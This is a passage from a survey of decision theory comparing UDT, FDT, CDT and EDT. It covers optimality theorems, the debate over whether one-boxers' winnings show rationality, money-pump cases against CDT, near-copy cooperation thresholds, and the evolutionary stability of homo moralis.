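Only the middle row, which compares agents, reverses when the predictor simulates UDT instead of the player. Someone who cares about acts recommends two boxes in both problems, and someone who cares about the outputs of UDT recommends one box in both. People usually mean the comparison of agents when they say that a theory wins.

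MacAskill also doubts that there is always a fact about whether a predictor is running *your* algorithm. Take two calculators that are identical, except that the second shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. They compute different functions if the minus sign has its usual meaning on both, but the same function if people in the second calculator's country use the sign the other way round. In MacAskill's view, only the interpretation of the symbols determines whether the functions are the same. That interpretation matters to a UDT player in Problem 1's setting, because taking both boxes gets $1,001,000 if the simulated program is somebody else's and $1,000 if it is the player's own. This is less of a worry when Omega runs an exact duplicate of the player's code on the same kind of machine, because any sensible interpretation will then treat the two alike.

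Fairness matters less to someone building an agent. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes an engineer who wants an agent to score as high as possible over its lifetime, in a world where somebody punishes followers of FDT by offering them only bad options. The engineer would be wise to build a different kind of agent, however unfair the punishment is. The engineer cares about how often each kind of problem will come up.

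Suppose a fraction *r* of the predictors in Newcomb's problem simulate UDT and the rest simulate the player. A UDT agent always gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent averages 1,000 + 1,000,000*r* dollars, so it does better only if *r* is above 99.9%. The token trade is more favourable to CDT. If a fraction *r* of opponents are BOT^UDT and the rest are exact copies of the player, UDT gets $200 every time and CDT averages 100 + 200*r* dollars, so CDT does better if *r* is above one half. The engineer could do better than both by building a program that cooperates with opponents that run its own code and exploits those that run UDT. But a predictor could simulate that program too.

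### What the optimality theorems cover

People often say that UDT is optimal on decision-determined problems. The simplest version of the claim follows from the rule for selecting policies. Every agent has some policy and gets that policy's average payoff, so an agent that picks the policy with the highest average does at least as well as any other. This argument depends on three conditions. The agent must use the same prior that you use to score the agents. The world must depend on the agent only through what it does or would do, since otherwise two agents with the same policy could get different payoffs. The agent must also use the true payoff of each policy in its calculations.

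The anti-Newcomb problem satisfies the first two conditions, so the third must fail when UDT takes one box. In that case the box is full for everyone, and the true payoffs are $1,001,000 for taking both boxes and $1,000,000 for taking one. A UDT agent that used these figures would take both. But then the simulated agent would also have taken both, the box would be empty, and the true payoffs would be $1,000 for taking both and nothing for taking one. Taking both is still the better choice under these payoffs, so a UDT agent can satisfy all three conditions only by taking both boxes and getting $1,000. Kosoy accepts this outcome for XDT. UDT gets $1,000,000 by using a different dependence function, under which taking both boxes leads to an empty box.

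Around the end of 2014, Benja Fallenstein proved more precise results using *provability logic*, the logic of statements like "there is a proof that…". In this setting, agents and problems are both formulas. A problem can run the agent to see what it does, but the agent can only prove things about the problem, because otherwise each would run the other forever. *Modal UDT* adapts the proof search that Soares and Fallenstein described to this setting, with a default act if the search finds nothing. A problem counts as fair if any two agents that take the same act get the same outcome.

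Fallenstein's first result is negative and makes drnickbone's argument precise. For any decision theory T expressible in this logic, there is an "evil" problem whose payoffs depend on what T does in that same problem. A player that does the same as T gets the second-best outcome, and a player that does anything else gets the best. The problem is fair because the outcome depends only on the player's act. T does worse than a rival that always takes some other act, so no theory is optimal on every fair problem.

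These agents are deterministic, but Kosoy notes that a theory can escape the simplest evil problem by randomizing evenly among its acts, because every agent then does equally well. The tie rule in the ten-box problem prevents this. Another critic pointed out that a CDT agent has to think for longer than the simulated agent to exploit it, so it isn't surprising that the CDT agent does better. That seems right for the ten-box problem, but it doesn't apply to Problem 1, where a CDT agent takes both boxes by dominance and doesn't need to know anything about the simulation.

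The positive result, which began as a theorem by Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran, covers every *provably* fair problem. For each one, adding some finite set of true axioms to ordinary arithmetic lets modal UDT get the best outcome available to any agent. In a fair problem, each act has one outcome, so there is a true list of which act leads to which outcome. Adding that list as an axiom lets modal UDT prove that the best act leads to the best outcome. It can't first find a proof that some act leads to a better outcome, because it would then take that act and, since its axioms are true, get an outcome that no agent can get.

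*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* shows that a strong enough axiom about the consistency of arithmetic is sufficient, so nobody has to put the answer to each problem into the axioms, which looks like cheating. How strong the axiom has to be still depends on the problem.

The two results are compatible because the version of modal UDT that does best can depend on the problem. For every provably fair problem, some version does as well as possible, but no single version does so on every problem. An evil problem built around one version is easy for a version with stronger axioms, which can prove what the weaker version will do and then act differently, but the stronger version has an evil problem of its own. Likewise, if Omega simulates one particular version of modal UDT in the anti-Newcomb problem, some stronger version takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

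The positive result also requires the problem to run the agent, so even a simple predictor that reasons about the agent instead of simulating it can fall outside the result. A related theorem covers problems that predict the agent by looking for a proof of what it will do. In one problem, the agent gets the good outcome if arithmetic proves that it takes act *a*, and in another, if arithmetic proves that it doesn't. An agent that always takes *a* succeeds in the first, and one that never takes *a* succeeds in the second, but no agent that decides by checking what is provable succeeds in both. It would have to act differently in the two problems, and arithmetic would have to prove that it did. If arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable, and such an agent would act the same way in both. A proof that it acts differently would therefore amount to a proof that arithmetic is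 consistent, and Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

### Whether every "you" has to change

dankane's charge was that UDT is optimal only if every "you" in a problem still means the player when another theory takes UDT's place. For the informal theorem, this is correct, as the two rules for filling the box show. Nothing in the word "optimal" tells you which rule the predictor follows. The description of the problem has to do that, and a defender of UDT who rewrites "UDT" as "you" has changed the problem.

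The charge doesn't apply to the modal theorem in the same way. In *Third-person counterfactuals*, Fallenstein distinguishes the suppositions an agent makes while deciding from those an observer makes when judging the agent afterwards. Modal UDT decides by supposing that its own program returns something else. The optimality theorem concerns whether *another agent* would have done better in the same problem, with any program that the problem names left unchanged. This is the comparison dankane insisted on. Fallenstein, Soares and Easwaran chose it because it seemed easier to reason about, although Fallenstein thinks we really care about whether a different act by the same agent would have had a better result.

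So UDT has an optimality theorem even by dankane's standard, but only because the theorem lets the version of UDT vary with the problem. It does not guarantee optimal results for a program already written, and dankane's BOT^1893463 targeted such a program.

Fallenstein also tried the other standard, which keeps the agent fixed and varies its act. On this definition, an act leads to an outcome if arithmetic proves that the act implies the outcome and doesn't prove that the agent will not take the act. The second condition excludes conclusions that follow only from a contradiction. If every act leads to some outcome, modal UDT always takes one with the best outcome. Fallenstein calls this result "rather trivial", because the standard for judging the agent is nearly the same as the agent's decision rule, and reports that the definition gives intuitively wrong answers in some cases. By a standard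 of this kind, UDT does as well as it can in the anti-Newcomb problem, since taking both boxes would have led to $1,000. CDT also does as well as it can by a standard based on its own suppositions, under which taking one box would always have cost it $1,000.

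## Whether the theory that wins more is more rational

If each theory does well by its own suppositions, money looks like a more neutral way to compare them. One-boxers usually leave Newcomb's problem far richer than two-boxers. In 1981, David Lewis reported that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers still disagree about whether the taunt is a good argument.

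### The taunt and the causal reply

Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, imagines two players who face the problem once a month for many months, forgetting each round before the next. Eva follows EDT and usually gets $1,000,000. Casey follows CDT and usually gets $1,000. The argument is that this gap is best explained by Eva choosing rationally and Casey not. Wells prefers this version to one with the premise that a rational choice has the highest expected return given that you make it. That premise is EDT's own rule, so a causal theorist has no reason to accept it.

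Gibbard and Harper gave the standard reply in 1978, and Lewis and James Joyce, another defender of CDT, later endorsed it. They argue that Eva is richer because she had better options. Her opaque box was usually full, so she could have had $1,001,000 but took only $1,000,000. Casey's was usually empty, so he could have had nothing or $1,000, and he took the $1,000. If Casey had been in Eva's position, he would have left with more than she did.

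Wells supports the reply with a game in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eye colour. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz compares the taunt to advising people to fly first class because first-class passengers are rich.

These analogies show that people with better judgement can end up with less money, but an evidential theorist can accept that. Players in Wells's game know their own eye colour before they choose, so EDT also recommends taking both boxes there. But in Newcomb's problem, your choice is your best evidence about what is in the box.

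In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) questions whether two-boxers lacked the opportunity to get rich. In the example, Jones can press one of two buttons on a machine. O pays $1,000 and M pays nothing. Black wants to reward anyone who presses M. A chip in Jones's brain checks for a neural pattern that always appears shortly before someone chooses M and may also appear before someone chooses O. If the chip finds the pattern, Black sets the machine to pay an extra million whichever button Jones presses. The chip doesn't find it, and Jones presses O and gets $1,000.

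Ahmed argues that Jones could have pressed M, but not without getting a million, so Jones could have got a million. The second premise comes from the free will debate, where many philosophers think someone like Black can remove an opportunity without ever intervening. A causal theorist who disagrees can say that the pattern was absent, so pressing M would have paid nothing. Whether Jones had the opportunity therefore depends on whether you hold the earlier state of Jones's brain fixed when you imagine the other choice.

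### Two ways to keep score

Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants, Erica and Chloe. Their transparent box holds $10,000, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. Gallow writes the average return from act A, in the circumstances that someone who chooses B can expect, as

CER(A | B) = Σ P(K | B) × V(A and K)

Each K is one of Lewis's dependency hypotheses, such as the opaque box being full, and V is the value of the result. The formula gives four averages.

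| | Circumstances of a one-boxer | Circumstances of a two-boxer |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box** | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| **Take both boxes** | $910,000 | $110,000 |

Erica, the one-boxer, compares $900,000 with $110,000, scoring each act in the circumstances that usually go with it. Chloe, the two-boxer, compares the acts within a column, where taking both boxes is always $10,000 better. The same choice between a diagonal and a column arises in dankane's table of bots.

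Chloe's method holds the opponent fixed, as CDT does when it compares acts. Wells makes the connection explicit by defining a player's "circumstance" as one of these hypotheses, K, so that giving two players equal opportunities means comparing them under the same K. Two-boxers are certain to win a contest scored this way, so their victory adds nothing to the case for CDT. Erica's scoring has the same weakness, because it reproduces EDT's formula.

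Chloe's method also has a problem when no act dominates. In another round, the predictor puts $100 behind whichever of two doors it expects you not to open, and is right 80% of the time. If you always open the black door, you average $20, but opening the white door in those same games would average $80. If you always open the white door, black looks better for the same reason, so both choices fail Chloe's test.

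Chloe tries choosing each door half the time, which seems to be worth $50. But if the predictor can foresee each individual pick, this still earns only $20. In a similar game, envelope Y contains $20, and envelope X contains $100 only if the predictor expects you to take Y. If the predictor is 90% accurate, X and Y look equally good to Chloe when her chance of taking X is seven eighths. Anyone who plays that way averages $11.25, while someone who always takes Y gets $20. Chloe eventually decides to judge a choice by how much wealth it creates, not by how much the player ends up with.

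### Wells's game with equal opportunities

Wells thinks winnings can be good evidence of rationality if everyone has the same chances, and designed *Newcomb Coin Toss* to meet that condition. The game has five steps:

1. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether a box will contain a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000.
2. A predictor forecasts whether you will buy the box for $3,000 or take it for free.
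3. The predictor turns a light on if the box contains the cheque and she expects you to take it for free. She turns the light off if the box contains the invoice and she expects you to buy it. Otherwise she tosses a coin to set the light.
4. You look at the light for free, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.
5. You buy the box or take it for free.

EDT favours buying, even though it costs $3,000 and gets you the same box. Suppose the predictor is perfect and you see that the light is on. If you buy, she must have predicted that, and she would have turned the light off if the box held an invoice, so it must hold the cheque. If you take the box for free, there is still a one-third chance that it holds an invoice. Similar reasoning favours buying when the light is off. The table gives the averages that a follower of EDT would calculate, before any fee.

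| What you know | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| **The light is on** | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| **The light is off** | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| **You haven't looked** | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

After the agent sees the light, buying is better whether the light is on or off. Before the agent sees it, planning to buy is much worse, because the light depends on what the predictor expects the agent to do. The light is on for a quarter of buyers and three quarters of those who take the box for free.

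Eva knows that she will buy if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee and then takes the box for free. She loses $1,000 a month on average. Casey looks, takes the box for free whatever the light shows, and gains $1,000 a month. Wells shows that the two still choose this way if the predictor is 99% accurate, and concludes that EDT is false.

Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that Casey can't bind himself either, so Eva's inability to do so doesn't explain why he does better.

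### Ahmed's answer

In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has described a problem in which followers of EDT do worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He identifies four possible decision problems in Wells's example and argues that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. He also offers a different case in which the two have equal opportunities and followers of CDT end up poorer.

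In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) summarises Ahmed's complaint that Eva and Casey aren't in the same position when the game begins. Eva knows she will use EDT later and Casey knows he will use CDT, so Eva can expect to lose $2,000 by looking, while Casey can expect to gain $1,000. And among players who have seen the same light, those who buy do about $333 better on average.

Weatherson objects that Newcomb's problem fails Ahmed's test too. A two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full, so they also have different beliefs about their situation. An evidential theorist might answer that the two agree about how likely the box is to be full given each choice, whereas Eva and Casey disagree about what will follow from looking. But Eva and Casey disagree only because EDT will tell Eva to buy, so it is hard to use their disagreement to excuse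 EDT's losses.

### Selling boxes to a causal theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses the argument from winnings against CDT in a case that the standard reply doesn't cover. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and you may buy one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted you would not buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and you have no method of choosing that she can't foresee. The table shows your net gain.

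| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Buy box 1** | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| **Buy box 2** | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| **Buy nothing** | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box you buy has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth 75 cents on average. Since it costs a dollar, you lose an average of 25 cents by buying, and a follower of EDT therefore buys nothing.

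If you follow CDT, you hold yesterday's prediction fixed. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be your probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Box 1 is full with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂, and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These probabilities sum to at least 1, so at least one is a half or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, and you buy it, but as soon as you have paid, you expect it to be empty.

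A worse offer does not explain this loss. In Newcomb's problem, Casey could not have left with a million once the opaque box was empty. But a buyer here could always have kept the dollar, because buying nothing is worth the same whatever the seller predicted. People who refuse to buy usually get a better offer, since the seller tends to fill both boxes for them, but they do better than buyers without taking any of that money.

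Holding the prediction fixed doesn't justify the purchase either, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If you are sure you will buy one box, the other looks better, and if you are sure you will buy nothing, both look worth more than their price.

The seller also has a reason to set this up, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who gives money away. She only has to predict slightly better than chance. With 51% accuracy, she could put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3 and make an average of about a cent per sale.

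Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to call off the sale for 20 cents. A follower of CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose 25 cents on average, so they pay the 20 cents. They could have kept all their money by refusing both offers.

This resembles Eva's case in that each player pays to avoid a later situation in which they expect their own theory to choose badly. Wells would not accept Eva's inability to bind herself as an excuse, since a follower of CDT avoids her loss without any binding. By the same standard, a causal theorist can't excuse paying the 20 cents, because a follower of EDT doesn't pay them. A follower of UDT avoids both losses by following the best policy, which is to look at the light and take the box for free in Wells's game, and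 to buy nothing from the seller.

### How causal theorists can respond

Oesterheld and Conitzer consider several replies. One is that nobody could predict a true follower of CDT well enough. But people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage, as in rock-paper-scissors, and a seller who has the source code of a deterministic program can predict it perfectly. It would be strange to conclude that no such program could follow CDT.

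A buyer who chooses between the boxes by tossing an unpredictable coin gains 50 cents on average, even if the seller fills only one box. But as in Death in Damascus, ordinary CDT gives no reason to prefer the coin, so some of its followers won't toss one. The seller can also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes when she sees one. Tossing the coin then causes a loss, so a follower of CDT picks a box without it and the seller profits as before.

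Another reply is that an agent's outlook can reasonably change over time. That explains why followers of CDT would commit to one box before Newcomb's prediction but take both boxes after it. But in the sale of the boxes, the prediction comes before both decisions, and nothing between Monday and Tuesday changes what the buyer can affect.

CDT could also be modified. If its followers stuck on Tuesday to the plan they would have chosen on Monday, they would refuse to pay the 20 cents. But they would still buy a box if the seller made no Monday offer, because there would be only one decision. A more successful change lets the buyer use several probability estimates at once and judge each option by the estimate that makes it look worst. Box 1 is probably empty under some estimates and box 2 is probably empty under others, so the buyer refuses both. In Newcomb's problem the same agent still takes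 both boxes, because that is $1,000 better under every estimate.

This last option limits what the example can show. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it a "devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT, and it seems more damaging than Newcomb's problem, since the buyer could always have declined without paying anything. But it counts against averaging over one fixed set of probabilities, not against taking both boxes. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the causal dominance principle, on which the usual case for two-boxing rests, but still defend two-boxing on other grounds.

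### What to hold equal

Comparing players' winnings is useful only if the players faced the same choice, and Schwarz describes three ways to decide whether they did. Schwarz prefers to hold fixed everything outside the players' control, including the contents of the boxes, so two-boxers win Newcomb's problem. Ahmed holds fixed what the players know when they choose, so one-boxers win. Defenders of FDT seem to describe the choice more abstractly, so that two people can face the same choice even if one sees a million and the other sees an empty box.

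The abstract description is a problem for anyone who defends EDT with the taunt. When both boxes are transparent, followers of FDT usually find the million and followers of EDT usually don't. If wealth shows who is rational, FDT is more rational than EDT in this case. Wells describes a related game where you can look inside the opaque box for free or pay to choose without looking. With a 90% accurate predictor, a follower of EDT would pay up to $799,000 not to look, knowing they would take both boxes if they did. Someone who looked and still took one box would avoid the fee and end up even richer.

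Ahmed answers that once you see an empty box, a million is no longer a foreseeable result of anything you can do. Schwarz replies that this way of judging what is foreseeable already assumes EDT, but admits to having no neutral argument for holding the contents fixed either, and concludes that such arguments "always beg the question". Bales (2018) likewise argues in *Richness and Rationality* that the taunt leads to deadlock.

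In an example from Weatherson, which theory wins more depends on a number that neither theory uses at the point where they disagree. A player sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has predicted the player's strategy hears the announcement and guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin and announcement | Player gets if the demon guesses heads | Player gets if the demon guesses tails |
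|---|---|---|
| **Heads, Up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, Down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, Up** | 40 | 28 |
| **Tails, Down** | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" after heads. After tails, a follower of EDT says "Down", because the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays the player 44. This strategy also reveals when the coin has landed heads, so the player gets only 40 in that case and averages 42 overall. A player who follows Gallow's version of CDT says "Up" after tails too. The demon then learns nothing from the player's answer and guesses at random, so the player averages 127.

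Changing the 400 to 50 alters neither player's strategy, because the number affects only what happens after heads, but it lowers the causal player's average to 39.5, below the EDT player's. The change makes neither player's reasoning after tails better or worse. Weatherson concludes that average winnings show which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset, and that neither EDT nor Gallow's theory tells a player to choose on that basis.

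UDT does, so its followers always say "Up" when the prize is 400 and say "Down" after tails when the prize is 50. They do at least as well as followers of either rival theory in each version, but only because the contest measures exactly what they are trying to maximise.

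## Exact copies, near copies and mixed populations

UDT gets its advantage from opponents whose behaviour depends on your policy. Such dependence is plausible for an exact copy and implausible for a stranger, but many opponents fall between the two. They may run your program with different memories, follow your decision theory with different shortcuts, or come from a population in which only some players think as you do.

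### Memories and paint

The 2014 argument about BOT^UDT, which plays whatever UDT would play against it, raised this problem through the bot's memories. The bot contains a UDT program with one set of memories, and the UDT player facing it probably has a different set. That player can read the bot's code and adopt the policy "give only if the memories in the bot match mine". The program inside the bot then gives because its memories match, while the player, whose memories don't, keeps and collects $300, as a CDT player would.

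dankane thought this was silly. If irrelevant memories can matter, then UDT should also fail in the mirror game once somebody paints one copy red and the other blue. Each copy could decide that its own colour should keep while the other colour gives, and both would keep.

UDT's defenders replied that the two copies still reason identically, because each thinks in terms of "my colour" and "the other colour". They added that a UDT player scores its policies using the beliefs it had before it saw the paint. If the player was equally likely to be painted red or blue, the policies compare as follows.

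| Policy | If you are red | If you are blue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both colours give** | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| **Only red gives** | $0 | $300 | $150 |
| **Only blue gives** | $300 | $0 | $150 |
| **Neither gives** | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Both copies therefore give whether or not they are painted. Memories are more useful against BOT^UDT because the bot's memories are fixed in its code, whereas a painted opponent always has the colour you don't have.

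dankane accepted the point and changed the bot:

MBOT^X(Y) = X′(MBOT^X)

Here X′ is X with its irrelevant experiences drawn at random. The bot's author needs to know only roughly how likely the player originally thought each set of memories was, not which set the player has. Suppose a UDT player's policy is to give for a fraction *q* of the possible sets. The bot and the player then each give with probability *q*, and the player averages 100 + 100*q* dollars, like any player that randomises against its own bot. The best policy is to give regardless of the memories, which earns $200. A CDT player gets $300 from the same bot, so the amendment restores dankane's original example.

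Choosing a whole policy is essential here. If a player has one of a million equally likely sets of memories, it might decide only for that set and hold fixed what it would do with any other. Keeping gains it $100 and lowers the probability that the bot gives by one millionth, an expected loss of a fiftieth of a cent, so it keeps. But the same reasoning applies to every other set of memories, so the bot keeps too and the player gets $100.

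### Copies that need to differ

*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which you and an exact copy each name heads or tails. In the correlation game, you each get a point if you name the same side. You can pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet, and you will win because your copy will do the same. In the anti-correlation game, you each get a point if you name different sides, so any definite choice loses. Tossing a coin earns half a point on average if the two coins land independently, but nothing if they always land alike.

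Yet these are the same game with the labels swapped for one player. Ordinary game theory ignores labels, but *superrational* reasoning, in which players who are alike expect to choose alike, gives different results for the two versions. The post accepts the reasoning in both cases and concludes that theories like TDT won't produce a neater game theory than the classical one. This problem affects the token trade less, because its payoffs distinguish giving from keeping whatever the players call them.

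One commenter compared the two games to standard problems in distributed computing, the study of programs that run on many machines at once. One problem is getting machines to agree, and the other is getting identical machines to act differently. If each player can see whether it is player 1 or player 2, both can follow the policy "1 says heads, 2 says tails" and always win. Exchanging messages would help if their coins were independent, but exact copies in identical surroundings would send each other the same message.

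The drawback of visible numbers is that once players can tell themselves apart, nothing guarantees that twins in a prisoner's dilemma will do the same thing. The red and blue UDT players both give because that is their best policy, although they could have acted differently.

### Which program you are

Hanson (2009), in *What Program Are You?*, argued that no physical object has a unique program. This is an objection to a defence of UDT that someone might offer, that memories and paint are data and only the program matters. You can describe any object as a program running on data, but you can draw the line between them in an enormous number of places. At one extreme, the program is the laws of physics and the data is the arrangement of your particles. Everything in the universe then runs your program, and under TDT you would choose as if you controlled all of it. At the other extreme, each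 exact physical state is its own program, and you control only yourself.

Several commenters suggested treating the division as an input to the theory, like the agent's prior. An engineer who writes an agent already knows which part is the program. Hanson replied that the division rarely seemed obvious, and asked which part of a person would count as program. Another commenter answered that CDT needs a theory of identity too. A player in the prisoner's dilemma could identify with both players and choose among all four pairs of moves, but nobody thinks CDT should allow this.

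Yudkowsky, who devised TDT, denied that an agent has to settle on one description of itself. If you type 3 + 3 into a calculator and it shows 6, you can take that as a fact about addition, about the calculator's circuits, or about whether the sum is even. You may be able to infer something about a second calculator from each reading, and these inferences won't conflict if your logic is sound. Similarly, an agent should suppose that its decision formula has a certain output and work out what follows for everyone else.

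A commenter pointed out that this inference is the hard part when two players run slightly different programs. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody had a general method, but thought you would face the same problem if you watched two other agents play and learned what one of them chose. That is a fair defence against the charge that the problem is special to TDT, but a TDT player still has no general method for making the inference when it faces a near copy.

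### Different approximations of one theory

Yudkowsky also described approximation as an open problem. An agent that can only approximate the formula may reach a different answer than the formula would, and it isn't clear whether the agent should reason about the formula or its own approximation.

Followers of FDT could fail to cooperate with each other because they take different shortcuts in applying it. Real agents have limited computing power, so they have to take shortcuts, and agents built by different people will take different ones. An FDT diagram of two such agents has a variable for the ideal theory, with an arrow to each agent's actual calculation. The other agent's calculation isn't downstream of yours, so its behaviour stays fixed when you set your own output, and keeping looks $100 better. Both agents keep, even though each knows that the other is trying to follow FDT.

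Conditional probabilities, which Dai preferred for UDT, can lead to a different result. Suppose that neither agent knows what the ideal theory recommends, that each considers the two answers equally likely, and that each independently reaches the right answer 90% of the time. If you give, the probability that the other agent gives is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. If you keep, it is 18%. Giving is worth $164 and keeping $136. If the other agent's chance of giving is instead held fixed at 50%, giving is worth $100 and keeping $200. Conditional probabilities favour giving in this example as long as each agent is right more than about 85% of the time.

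But this works only while the agents don't know the ideal answer. If you learn that the ideal theory recommends giving, you know the other agent will give 90% of the time, and your own choice is no further evidence of what it will do. Conditional probabilities then favour keeping too, just as they favour smoking in the tickle defence.

A defender of the diagrams can reply that both agents may follow the ideal theory exactly on easy problems and take shortcuts only on hard ones. Two people might do the same short sum before trading tokens, even though they would draw different pictures if asked. Setting the result of that sum would then change both moves. This is plausible for the token trade, but if the agents handled easy problems even slightly differently, they would no longer be doing the same calculation. The agents could also agree on a standard way to approximate the theory, though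 the one with more computing power would have to give up some accuracy to match the other.

Alternatively, each agent could suppose that the *ideal theory* gives a different answer. Both agents are trying to follow that theory, so the supposition changes what both of them probably do. Nobody has worked this out in detail, and it departs from FDT's simple rule of setting the output of one's own calculation.

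### How much likeness is enough

If you accept that a near copy responds to some extent, the token trade gives a simple answer. Suppose the opponent makes the same choice as you with probability *r*. Otherwise it gives with probability *c*, whatever you do. Your average payoffs in dollars are:

Give: 200*r* + 200(1 − *r*)*c*

Keep: 100 + 200(1 − *r*)*c*

The terms containing *c* cancel, so giving is better by 200*r* − 100, which is positive exactly when *r* is above one half. You don't need to know how generous the opponent is when it isn't matching you.

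In the mirror game of *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, *r* is 1. If the copy instead matches your choice 95% of the time and keeps the money the other 5% of the time, you average $190 by giving and $100 by keeping. If it gives the other 5% of the time, the averages are $200 and $110. Giving earns you $90 more on average in both cases.

Lewis's threshold for the same game was 75% because he counted all correct predictions, including lucky ones. An opponent that matches you 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise can equally be described as one that follows you 60% of the time and tosses a coin the other 40%, since half of the tosses match you by luck. Its *r* is therefore 0.6. In the same way, a match rate of 75% corresponds to an *r* of 0.5.

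The rule is this simple because giving costs $100 whatever the opponent does. In another prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 5 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 7 and the other player gets 2. Cooperating then lowers your payoff by 2 against a cooperator but only by 1 against a defector, so *c* no longer cancels. Cooperation is better when *r* is above (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*), which rises from one third to one half as *c* goes from 0 to 1.

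You still need a decision theory to set *r*. Followers of CDT set it to zero, even for an exact copy. Followers of EDT estimate it from how strongly the two choices correlate, and followers of UDT estimate how likely the opponent's choice is to come from the same calculation as their own.

### Ninety-nine UDT players and one CDT player

In the 2014 thread, dankane gave a population of mostly UDT players as an example where CDT wins. Suppose 99% of a very large population follow UDT and 1% follow CDT. They meet in random pairs to play the token trade, and nobody can tell who follows which theory.

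A UDT player's opponent runs the same calculation 99% of the time and keeps the other 1%, so *r* is 0.99 and *c* is 0. Giving averages $198. If UDT recommended keeping, everyone would keep and get $100, so UDT players give. CDT players keep and average 0.99 × $300 + 0.01 × $100, or $298.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| **A UDT player and a CDT player in this population** | The CDT player earns $100 more |
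| **One UDT player switches to keeping and the rest still give** | That player gains $100 |
| **All the UDT players switch to keeping** | Each of them loses $98 |

dankane's claim that CDT wins is correct as a comparison of earnings. The CDT players' advantage is $100 whatever the mix, as long as the UDT players give. It doesn't follow that UDT players would do better if UDT recommended keeping, because then there would be nobody left to exploit. The CDT players would lose even more, since their average would fall from $298 to $100.

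A UDT player can't bring about the situation in the middle row by following UDT, since every machine that runs the program returns the same answer. Which program to install depends on how many machines the choice covers. An owner who wants to make money from a single machine should install CDT, but a manufacturer that supplies 99% of the machines and wants them to earn as much as possible should install UDT.

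The manufacturer's advantage may not last if owners copy whichever program earns more. CDT players always earn $100 more than givers, so they become more common. Once fewer than half the players follow UDT, *r* is below one half and the UDT players keep their money too. Both groups then earn $100, so copying the higher earner does not restore cooperation.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, asked which preferences survive this kind of competition. They describe a type of person, *homo moralis*, who chooses a strategy *x* against an opponent's strategy *y* to maximise

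(1 − *k*) π(*x*, *y*) + *k* π(*x*, *x*)

where π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff from playing *x* against *y*, and *k* is a number between 0 and 1 called the degree of morality. The π(*x*, *y*) term is a fixed-opponent evaluation, and the π(*x*, *x*) term is a responding-opponent evaluation. When *k* is 0, this is *homo oeconomicus*, the selfish agent of economics textbooks. When *k* is 1, it is *homo kantiensis*, named after Immanuel Kant, who does whatever would be best if everyone did it.

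The formula also gives the average winnings of someone whose opponent shares their strategy with probability *k* and otherwise plays *y*, so it is the same calculation as the one with *r*. In the token trade, a homo moralis therefore gives exactly when *k* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2, a population of such people shifts gradually from defection to cooperation as *k* rises. They always defect if *k* is at most one quarter, always cooperate if it is at least two thirds, and randomise in between. At *k* = ½ they cooperate two thirds of the time.

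In a working paper, also called *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) imagine a very large population in which people meet in random pairs. Partners have the same options and payoffs. They can't see each other's preferences, but each plays a best reply, by their own preferences, to what people in the population do. Preference types with higher average payoffs spread.

The result depends on the *index of assortativity*, which measures how strongly people tend to meet others of their own type. Suppose nearly everyone is of one type and a few newcomers are of another. The index is the probability that a member of the majority meets someone from the majority, minus the probability that a newcomer does. It is 0 if people meet at random, and 1 if they meet only their own type.

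Alger and Weibull call a type evolutionarily stable if, when it makes up almost the whole population, it earns more than any rare newcomer in every equilibrium. They prove that a homo moralis whose *k* equals the index is stable against all newcomers who would behave differently in that population, provided it always has a single best reply to the strategies it might settle on. They also prove that a type is unstable if it settles on a single strategy that this homo moralis would never settle on. This second result requires that, for each strategy, some possible newcomers are committed to it. Newcomers who behave exactly like the majority earn the same amount, so nothing drives them out.

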